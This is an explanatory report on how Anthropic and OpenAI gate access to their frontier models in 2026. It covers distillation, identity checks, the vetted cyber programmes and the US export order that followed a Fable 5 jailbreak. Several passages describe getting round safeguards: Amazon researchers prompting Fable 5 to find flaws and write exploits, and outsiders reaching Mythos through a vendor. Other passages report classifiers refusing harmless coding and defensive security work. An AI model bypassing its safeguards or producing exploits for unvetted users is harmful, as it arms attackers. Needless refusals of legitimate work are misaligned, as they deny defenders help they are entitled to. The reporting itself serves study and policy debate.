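They have a point, since Anthropic itself calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", and laboratories routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. No general law forbids it, and the US export rules do not prevent it because they do not cover hosted access. Anthropic's case rests mainly on its terms of service, which the laboratories broke by using false accounts and by being in China. Writers who have sued AI companies for training on their books also complain that their work was taken without permission,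 and the companies have sometimes rejected that complaint.

Anthropic also argues that models distilled in this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so abilities that help with weapons or hacking could spread without protection, especially if the laboratory publishes the weights. This is a reasonable worry, but a laboratory that trained an equally capable model without Claude could leave out the safeguards too. Distillation adds to the danger mainly by letting the laboratory build such a model sooner or more cheaply.

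An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The number of exchanges is not enough to settle the question, because a small set of well-chosen examples can teach a model more than millions of repetitive ones. If the official is right, hosting a model protects it much less than the comparison with downloaded weights suggests, because a competitor can acquire some of its abilities without obtaining the weights. Anthropic argues that export controls on chips still help, since large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips.

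### Passports and selfies

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identity documents, in what it called a "small number of cases" (Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*). It may ask when someone tries to use certain features, or as part of what it calls routine integrity checks. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that some users worried about what would happen to their data.

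According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users must photograph a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Scans, digital documents and student cards are not accepted. An outside company, Persona, collects and keeps the images, and Anthropic can view them when needed, such as to review an appeal. Anthropic says it does not train its models on them. Users whose document fails can try again several times and then ask for help.

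Someone verifying an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. These can show that a company exists but not who owns it, so Anthropic needs other information to enforce the 50% rule.

The check is also not well suited to stopping the distillation campaigns. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users* (2026), the privacy terms for verification data that Anthropic introduced in July cover its consumer plans, but not its developer platform or commercial agreements. The resellers had spread their traffic across the API and other companies' cloud services. Anthropic can verify businesses separately, but a passport check on consumers would miss much of that traffic.

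OpenAI introduced identity checks earlier, in April 2025, for organisations that want to use some of its more advanced models through its API. It asks them to have someone verify their identity with a government document, which can verify only one organisation every 90 days. That limit may matter more than the document, because a network of thousands of verified organisations would need thousands of people willing to lend their documents. ChatGPT uses Persona too, to check users' ages. Both companies also run vetted-access programmes for security work, which have stricter requirements.

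### Closed after a Russian passport

In October 2026, Claude users complained that Anthropic had closed their accounts as soon as they uploaded a Russian passport. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa, who used a paid account for work and had been charged for it two days before it was closed. Others lived in Georgia and Armenia. Anthropic told the user in Georgia that its systems had detected many signals of violations and that its staff had confirmed them, but it did not say what the violations were. Another user appealed without success.

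Users with Chinese passports had mixed results. Some passed the identity check and kept using Claude. One passed on 31 October but lost the account after a second review on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). Others could not change the type of document they had selected, or got stuck in a loop of support pages.

If Anthropic closed these accounts because of the passports, it went further than its published rules, which do not mention nationality. But some Russians abroad may have been banned because they opened their accounts while still in Russia. Anthropic has listed "account creation from an unsupported location" among the reasons for a ban after verification. Visits home or a Russian payment card might also have contributed to a ban. The mixed results for Chinese passports suggest that nationality was at most one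 factor among several. People who pass a check rarely post about it, so checks go wrong less often than the complaints suggest.

By 12 November Anthropic had published no figures for checks or closures, so nobody outside the company could tell whether it had wrongly shut out a handful of people or thousands. It had not commented on the Russian complaints when Meduza reported them. A passport is poor evidence of where someone lives, so a residence permit or local driving licence would fit the published rule much better, and Anthropic could ask for one before closing an account. If it does close accounts because of nationality, the same check on a Russian living in Boston or Berlin could conflict with American civil rights law or the EU's ban on refusing customers by nationality.

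An account that breaks a regional ban can be closed for a puzzling, unrelated reason. TMTPost's *Claude封号简史*, a Chinese history of Claude bans, describes a user who knew that mainland China was off limits and at first wrote to Claude only in English to avoid attention. After more than a year, Anthropic closed the account, saying the user seemed to be under 18.

### Revenue from rule-breakers

Anthropic's financial disclosures give the best indication of how many excluded customers get in. In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, the company estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year came from customers who were breaking its usage policy or commercial terms. It recorded this revenue before it restricted or closed their accounts.

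van Ess (2026), in *How to analyze 1,503,894 words in 22 minutes*, applied those percentages to the $16.3 billion Anthropic earned in the first half and got $814 million to $1.14 billion. TMTPost used an estimate of about $33 billion for all nine months, which gives $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. TMTPost thinks Chinese users account for a considerable part of this, but the filing's percentage covers every kind of violation, including spam and fraud by customers in permitted countries. It may also miss violators whom Anthropic has not noticed.

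A 5% to 7% share of revenue means that the rules keep out far fewer people than they forbid, though it does not show how many gave up at the first obstacle. It also gives Anthropic a conflict of interest much like a bank's. The company warned investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026)). Anthropic gives up some revenue whenever it closes a paying account, and it chose to exclude Chinese-owned companies when no law required it. But a reseller with thousands of accounts brings in revenue until someone investigates, so an outside inspector would want to know how long Anthropic usually takes to close an account after the first warning sign.

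## Vetted access to models with strong hacking ability

The regional rules decide whether someone may have a Claude account at all. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also used checks to decide how much help with hacking an approved user gets. Defenders need this help too. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and a defender often has to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw, to find out whether it matters. Both companies therefore block most of this work for the public and allow it for vetted people and organisations. They host these models themselves or through cloud companies, so they can watch for misuse and withdraw access.

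### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, all based in the United States: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The partners could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, and to simulate attacks on their own defences. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million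 in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output.

Most organisations could join only if Anthropic invited them. WaveSpeed, a software vendor, quotes Anthropic's documentation describing access as "invitation-only", with no way to sign up. Maintainers of open-source software, however, could apply through Anthropic's Claude for Open Source programme. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations lobbied Anthropic for two months to be let in.

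On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The criterion in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) was that a successful attack on each partner's code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet security requirements before getting access.

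Anthropic started with large defenders mainly because many other organisations depend on their code, so one repair protects all of them. It also wanted to give these defenders a head start, because it expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards. It did not think anyone yet had safeguards good enough for a public release.

This is a good argument for widely shared software. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a small clinic in Portugal benefits without using Mythos. The argument is weaker for software that only one organisation runs, since nobody else will look for flaws in it. Anthropic itself thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools.

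### The same model with different safeguards

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both models share the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they differ in their safeguards, especially the classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a weaker model answers instead.

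Anthropic deliberately set these classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so a programmer looking for security flaws in their own code might get the weaker model. The identity check determines who is exempt from most of the blocking, not who can use the underlying model.

Gated access therefore also depends on the public version's safeguards. Someone who could fully bypass Fable 5's classifiers would have much of what Mythos 5 offers without being vetted. Anthropic said at the end of June nobody had yet found a technique that unlocked a wide range of harmful behaviour, though people had found narrower ones.

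In August, Anthropic began to offer Mythos 5 inside other security tools. Customers of these tools receive a result, such as a suggested fix, but cannot instruct the model themselves, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). This allows many more defenders to benefit with less vetting. But a list of flaws could also help an attacker, so whoever runs the tool still has to make sure that customers scan only their own code.

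### Applying for a tier

Anthropic replaced invitations with applications on 6 October. It had been running a separate Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the safeguards on its less capable models for approved security professionals. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. Glasswing members move to the highest tier. The terms below come from Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*.

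| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, studying malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Writing exploits, attacking systems with the owner's permission | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

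Applicants must pass Anthropic's usual identity check for individuals or organisations and describe their security work. Red Team applicants also need evidence of this work, such as professional certificates or a redacted report of a past test. An established testing firm can rely on a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

Organisations must also attest to their own security, which for the two higher tiers includes background checks on staff. An attestation is only a self-declaration, but Anthropic's software enforces some of the other conditions. On its developer platform, for example, an organisation that exceeds its maximum number of users loses access until it removes some. Anthropic normally keeps records of use to look for abuse, though some customers with an exemption can avoid this.

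The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that Anthropic tested the lower two tiers with 50 hacking tasks on Claude Opus 5.5. The safeguards blocked all 50 tasks for users outside the programme and 46 for those with Defense Access. They blocked none for users with Red Team Access, and the model completed 34 of those tasks, the same number as without safeguards.

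These results make it reasonable to approve a Defense applicant in two days based on a passport, because the classifiers still stop most of the dangerous work. At the Red Team tier, the classifiers did not hinder these tasks, so safety depends on choosing the right organisations, on whom those organisations let in, and on noticing misuse afterwards. If all of the roughly 200 Glasswing members filled their 25 places in the highest tier, about 5,000 people could use the least restricted version.

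### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI started with a wider group. In April it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model for security work, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme (Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026)). OpenAI wrote in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that defenders should have broad access, but that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

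In August, OpenAI divided access into two tiers. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026), Daybreak Blue gives access to general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, which members can use to write and test exploits. Both tiers accept individuals and organisations. IT Brief New Zealand reported that OpenAI verifies members' identities, requires secure accounts and monitors use.

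Applicants who verify their identity may still be refused. OpenAI asks about their security work and the account they plan to use, and considers whether they can "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", a criterion that probably favours people who are already well known. A large contract does not guarantee access to the specialised models. Members may not resell access or use it in products for their own customers. This rule would exclude honest resellers as well as resellers like those that supplied Chinese laboratories with Claude.

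OpenAI became more restrictive as its models improved. When it released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, it admitted only a select group of Daybreak Red customers and planned to admit the rest later. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model wrote working exploits for 948 known Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic, by contrast, started with about 50 invited organisations and later accepted applications from individuals. The two companies' programmes are now quite similar, although they initially disagreed about how many people to trust.

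### The government's part

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security on 2 June, hours after Anthropic announced the Glasswing expansion. The order, which CyberScoop called "scaled-back", relied on a voluntary framework for developers and set up a clearinghouse for government agencies to handle information about vulnerabilities.

At the end of June, Anthropic built on the order by committing to let officials test important new models and their safeguards before a broad release, to tell the government about serious misuse and to take part in the clearinghouse. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a group of partners and shared their names with the government. Sharing a customer list in advance lets officials object to someone on it, even if no law requires a licence.

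Despite the voluntary approach, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days after the executive order. When it allowed Mythos 5 to return, it first approved access for only a set of American organisations. Anthropic was still discussing the other domestic and foreign partners with officials when the controls ended on 30 June.

Officials now also help vet individual customers. Anthropic's guide says the company reviews every application for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government". A foreign electricity company that wants to test its own grid with the least restricted model must therefore accept scrutiny by American officials. Those officials may know about threats that Anthropic does not, but they may also have diplomatic or commercial reasons to prefer some applicants. A rejected applicant may not learn whose objection led to the rejection.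 Anthropic has asked for binding rules and a transparent process that would apply equally to all leading developers, which would be better than private consultation.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

In its *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May, Anthropic said that it and its partners, the defenders it had given access, had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. By October, Anthropic was reporting at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from Glasswing between April and July, based on a survey of some of the partners. It thought the true impact was at least five times higher.

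Far fewer repairs are visible from outside. The public counts mostly concern open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic counted | Number | Known to be fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Serious flaws reported to open-source maintainers | 530 | 75 |
| 22 May | Flaws of any severity disclosed to them | 1,596 | 97 |
| 8 September | All findings in its public ledger | 26,153 | 202 |
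| 2 November | All findings in its public ledger | 37,966 | 217 |

The second row comes from a dashboard that Coopersmith (2026) quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to an open-source security mailing list. The ledger figures come from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a security company that had been tracking Anthropic's claims since April and called the result a "staggering failure".

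That is too harsh, because the total includes suspected flaws that nobody has confirmed or reported to the maintainers. The number of fixes is probably also too low. Anthropic updates the ledger infrequently, and VulnCheck itself traced 442 CVE entries to the company, twice as many as the ledger lists as fixed. But the trend is poor. In about two months, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded only 15 more fixes. Some maintainers had already asked it in May to send reports more slowly.

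The quality of the reports is disputed too. By May, independent security firms and Anthropic had checked 1,752 of the findings that Mythos rated as serious. About 91% were real flaws, but only 62% were serious. In October, Anthropic began offering open-source projects free scans that leave more of the checking to the maintainers. The project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports it received and rated six others as low severity.

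The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details (Schneier 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of an unrepaired flaw, but that doesn't prevent it from publishing how many flaws each partner has fixed.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, and took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that defenders repaired the flaws in time or that attackers had easier ways in, so the figure does not measure how much the programme reduced hacking. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged on 8 October that it had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

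The best results seem to come from organisations that own their code and can pay people to repair it. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber found another 81 serious flaws in Firefox, and that Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after. Companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to companies fixing their own software. That explanation supports its decision to begin with large defenders, but the Opus 4.7 result also suggests that many organisations could have done much useful work without Mythos.

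### Uninvited users

At least one group reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a handful of people from a private online forum had been using the model regularly for two weeks. According to Fortune (2026), one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group combined that person's access with leaked information about the company's practices. They had not used the model for cyberattacks and still had access when the story appeared.

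Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its vendors' systems, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). If Bloomberg's account is right, stricter vetting of the Glasswing partners would not have stopped the group, because it got access through a supplier. Mistral had a similar problem in 2024, when an employee of a customer leaked one of its models.

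The reported two weeks of use are worrying, since monitoring is supposed to be the main advantage of hosting. Monitoring may have missed the group because its members avoided hacking tasks, which would also make them less dangerous. But Anthropic had admitted only about 50 organisations at the time, so strangers should have been easier to notice than they will be among thousands of approved users.

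### Who is left out

Most of Glasswing's first members were the sort of organisation that already had the best security teams. The June expansion made it more international, but Anthropic gave only a minimum number of countries, not the share of partners from each, so the American share is unknown. Axios reported that the 200 or more members included some governments, and Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos Preview by May. But the June order cut off partners abroad, which showed that allied governments could not count on keeping access.

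Most small firms and independent researchers could use only less capable models for the first six months. One independent researcher wrote for AppSec Santa (2026) that Claude blocked their security work in the morning and Anthropic approved them for its verification programme that afternoon. However, the programme did not yet include Mythos. In August many defenders were still complaining that leading models often refused their requests (Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026)).

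The October tiers are much fairer. A lone researcher can now apply to use Mythos for defensive work, and the current version, Mythos 5.2, costs about a third as much as Mythos Preview did (Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*). But the programme still favours established companies. A freelancer who tests clients' defences cannot apply for Red Team Access as an individual. A small firm without an industry accreditation or a CVE credit must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and provide evidence of recent work. Even then, it needs separate approval to use Claude for its clients.

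These conditions are reasonable for a tier with so few safeguards, since anyone can register a company in an afternoon. They will still exclude some very good hackers, who often work alone and have no certificates. OpenAI's Daybreak Red, which accepts approved individuals, may suit them better. Having two companies to try helps honest and dishonest applicants alike.

Neither company offers much of an appeal. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence, and they keep any lower tier of access they already have. It can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI's June guidance explains how approved users can complain about a blocked request but describes no appeal for rejected applicants. A researcher who thinks either company has made a mistake therefore has to persuade that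 same company to reverse its decision.

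## The June 2026 US order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the US government ordered the company to block foreigners' access to that model and to Mythos 5, the less restricted version for vetted defenders. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it turned both models off for everybody. The government lifted the order after eighteen days, and no court ruled on whether it was legal.

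### Three letters

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order in a letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence to export or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times. The requirement also covered transfers to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn.

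Within hours, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, though its other models kept working. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the government was recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Over the following days, its technical staff met officials almost daily, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

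On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter exempted organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number of approved companies and federal agencies at more than 100. Lutnick could change the list at any time.

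Four days later, a third letter lifted the licence requirement for both models. Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose it if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to the German broadcaster DW.

| Dates in 2026 | Customers with access to Fable 5 | Customers with access to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | None | None |
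| 26 to 30 June | None | Approved US organisations, including their foreign staff |
| From 1 July | The public again, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with others under discussion |

### Sorting users by nationality

To obey the first letter without a shutdown, Anthropic would have had to know each user's location, citizenship and, for non-Americans, immigration status. The order covered both foreign persons and foreign destinations, so, read literally, it required a licence to serve an American in Paris as well as a French student in Boston. Immigration status mattered because "foreign person" excludes permanent residents and refugees, although Anthropic and most news reports wrote of "foreign nationals".

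A provider can estimate a user's location from an internet address, but it normally has no record of citizenship or immigration status. Anthropic had begun asking some users for identity documents in April, but that check would not have been enough. Anthropic accepts driving licences, which usually do not show citizenship. A foreign passport does not show whether its holder has a green card, and many Americans have no passport.

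Time was an even bigger problem, because the order took effect immediately. If Anthropic had 200 million users and could check a million a day, checking them all would have taken more than six months. It could in principle have readmitted Americans as they proved their status, but Fable 5 did not return for anyone until the government lifted the controls. Anthropic at first called the order a misunderstanding, so it may have expected to settle the matter long before a nationality check was ready.

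*The Fable Fiasco*, from the US think tank R Street Institute, argues that export controls can only work where there is a physical chokepoint. Anthropic's servers were a chokepoint, and the company used them to cut off access worldwide in an evening. The problem was more that Anthropic lacked information about its users. A government can therefore switch off a hosted model much more easily than it can restrict it to its own citizens.

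The order was meant to exclude only foreigners, and it shut them all out, but it also shut out every American customer. The foreign users included security staff in allied countries and Canadian programmers, and the first letter made no distinction between them and Russian spies.

The shutdown provides no evidence about whether nationality checks reduce misuse, because no users were checked. It also doesn't show whether foreign users were more dangerous than Americans, or how many would have lied about their nationality. Even a fall in hacking during those eighteen days would have been hard to interpret, since attackers could use other models and some defenders had lost access to their best one. If there had been checks, the resellers that supplied Chinese laboratories with Claude through thousands of false accounts would presumably have looked for American identities to use.

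The second letter replaced the nationality test with a list of approved organisations. A Canadian engineer at a listed company could use Mythos 5, but an American at an unlisted one could not. This was far more practical because officials had to consider about a hundred organisations instead of millions of people. It also shifted the vetting of individuals to their employers, who already knew them.

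The demand for nationality checks may outlast the order. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. A company that adopts such checks as a precaution, without an order requiring them, faces the same civil rights laws as an employer that asks for too many documents.

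### What Amazon found

US officials and Anthropic agree that the dispute began with a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, had found the jailbreak for Fable 5. The two sides disagree about how serious it was and how Anthropic responded.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. In this version, which Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the export control was a last resort. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior official said the company had not taken the problem seriously enough. The article also says that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked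 the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything. The source said officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been at a wellness retreat.

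Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The model identified some vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 were among those that found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

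If these results are right, Amazon's examples gave an attacker nothing that was not already available elsewhere. But Anthropic tested only what Amazon's report contained, so someone more skilled might have got further with the same technique. Anthropic also chose the models and had a great deal of money at stake. However, the government has published no evidence of its own, and only Anthropic's account is detailed enough for someone with Amazon's report to check.

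Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the body that makes such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a hole, but if Anthropic reports CAISI's view accurately, it is hard to see why this one justified a worldwide ban.

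Some observers suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) observed that the government was now treating the company as too dangerous for government use and its models as too dangerous for foreigners. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. But officials also persuaded OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with them, to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. Bad relations probably made a quick agreement harder, whether or not they caused the order.

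### The repair and the promises

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. This figure does not cover other jailbreaks. The classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic did not say how many, so outsiders cannot weigh these false refusals against the classifier's benefits.

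The new classifier may not have achieved much. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's tests had shown that this model could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. Anthropic had also said that other public models could find these flaws without a jailbreak. Unless Opus 4.8 also refuses, a user whose request is blocked may get much the same help from it. The classifier makes more sense as a way to reassure officials, or to stop people from building on the jailbreak to do something worse.

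Anthropic agreed to earlier government testing of its models and safeguards, and promised to assign staff to work alongside the testers. It also promised to provide computing power for government research, show officials its reports on misuse before publishing them, and help write a voluntary industry-wide standard. Lutnick's last letter summarized the commitments as finding and fixing security risks, agreeing on protocols for future models, and reporting malicious activity.

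The industry standard might have prevented the dispute if it had existed in June. Anthropic is drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each one by:

- how much ability it adds beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it assists;
- how much effort an attacker needs to make use of it;
- how easily someone could discover it.

Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first of these based on Anthropic's evidence, but officials who believed it unlocked Mythos-level hacking would have scored it high. A shared scale would require both sides to name the tasks and run the same comparison, though it could not settle such a disagreement.

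The government has not adopted a public standard of its own. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) notes that officials presented their evidence verbally and settled the matter through private letters. Nobody outside the negotiations knows what triggered the order or what was enough to end it. The center also warns that companies may share less about vulnerabilities if openness leads to a recall. This danger seems real, because Amazon's researchers were doing what security researchers are supposed to do, and Amazon's own customers lost access as a result.

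### From a letter to a licence requirement

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell one company that a transaction needs a licence without first publishing a rule. His was the first such letter to cover all foreigners. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department regularly sends such letters to chip exporters, usually about particular Chinese customers.

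Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind the EAR. This section allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

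On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties questioned whether the order was a proper use of export control powers. In their letter, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether officials had followed the consultation and public notice process that section 4817 requires. Kessler later said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that an "is informed" letter did not need such a review. That may be true of these letters in general, but it does not address the members' question about section 4817.

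The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Given what Mythos 5 can do, officials had reason to worry about those services, but it is much less clear why the provision would justify restricting a nurse in Japan. Spies could operate through accounts in friendly countries, as Chinese laboratories had done through resellers, but they could also use American accounts, so this risk supports better monitoring more than a ban on foreigners.

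### Is a model "technology"?

Under the EAR, information counts as technology only if it is needed to develop, produce or use something else, and the letter did not say what else Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were needed for. Mayer Brown notes that the EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996, when it could not have meant models like these.

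Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have been controlling. The first is the model's weights, which fit the definition best. But customers never receive the weights, so controlling them would affect only the foreign employees who work with them, including some of the people needed to repair the safeguards. The second is the model's answers. Instructions for building a controlled hacking tool could count as technology, whether a person or a model wrote them. The third is any access to the running model, which the order appears to cover.

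The argument that some of the models' answers are export-controlled would support a narrower rule than the one Lutnick issued. Most people use Fable 5 for tasks like ordinary programming, and answers about a spreadsheet are not export-controlled. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter named the two models, not any type of answer. To defend a ban on all access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers, so its case would again depend on the disputed jailbreak.

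### Is using a hosted model an export?

BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that giving foreigners remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026, and much of the software industry relies on them.

The deemed-export rule supports the same conclusion, because it covers only releases that reveal the technology. BIS said in 2016 that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. Fable 5's users do not see its weights, design or source code.

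The government's best reply is probably that users can gradually extract the technology through distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this with compiled software, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back to the source code. The comparison is useful but not decisive, since Anthropic says laboratories have distilled Claude on a large scale. Still, one person's questions transfer very little. A rule designed to stop distillation would be based on the number and pattern of requests, because a user's nationality is hardly any evidence of distillation.

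Congress has also acted as though BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Three contrary opinions on their own website would make it hard for officials to argue that the bill only clarifies a power they already have.

The essay also suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the EAR's exclusion for published software. That defence looks weaker, because the public could use Fable 5 but could not obtain or redistribute the model itself. Overall, the government had a plausible claim over foreign employees who handled the weights but a poor one over ordinary users, who were nearly everyone the order affected.

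Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead have published a temporary control in the EAR category for newly identified items. Every developer could then have seen which abilities worried the government, whereas only Anthropic learned from the private letter that it needed a licence. Sanctions law, another option, already covers some cloud services, but it exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

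### Legion LegalTech

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June, naming Lutnick among the defendants. Legion is an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada. According to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, Legion said it had instantly lost the tool central to its development work, and that restoring access later could not make up for the lost progress.

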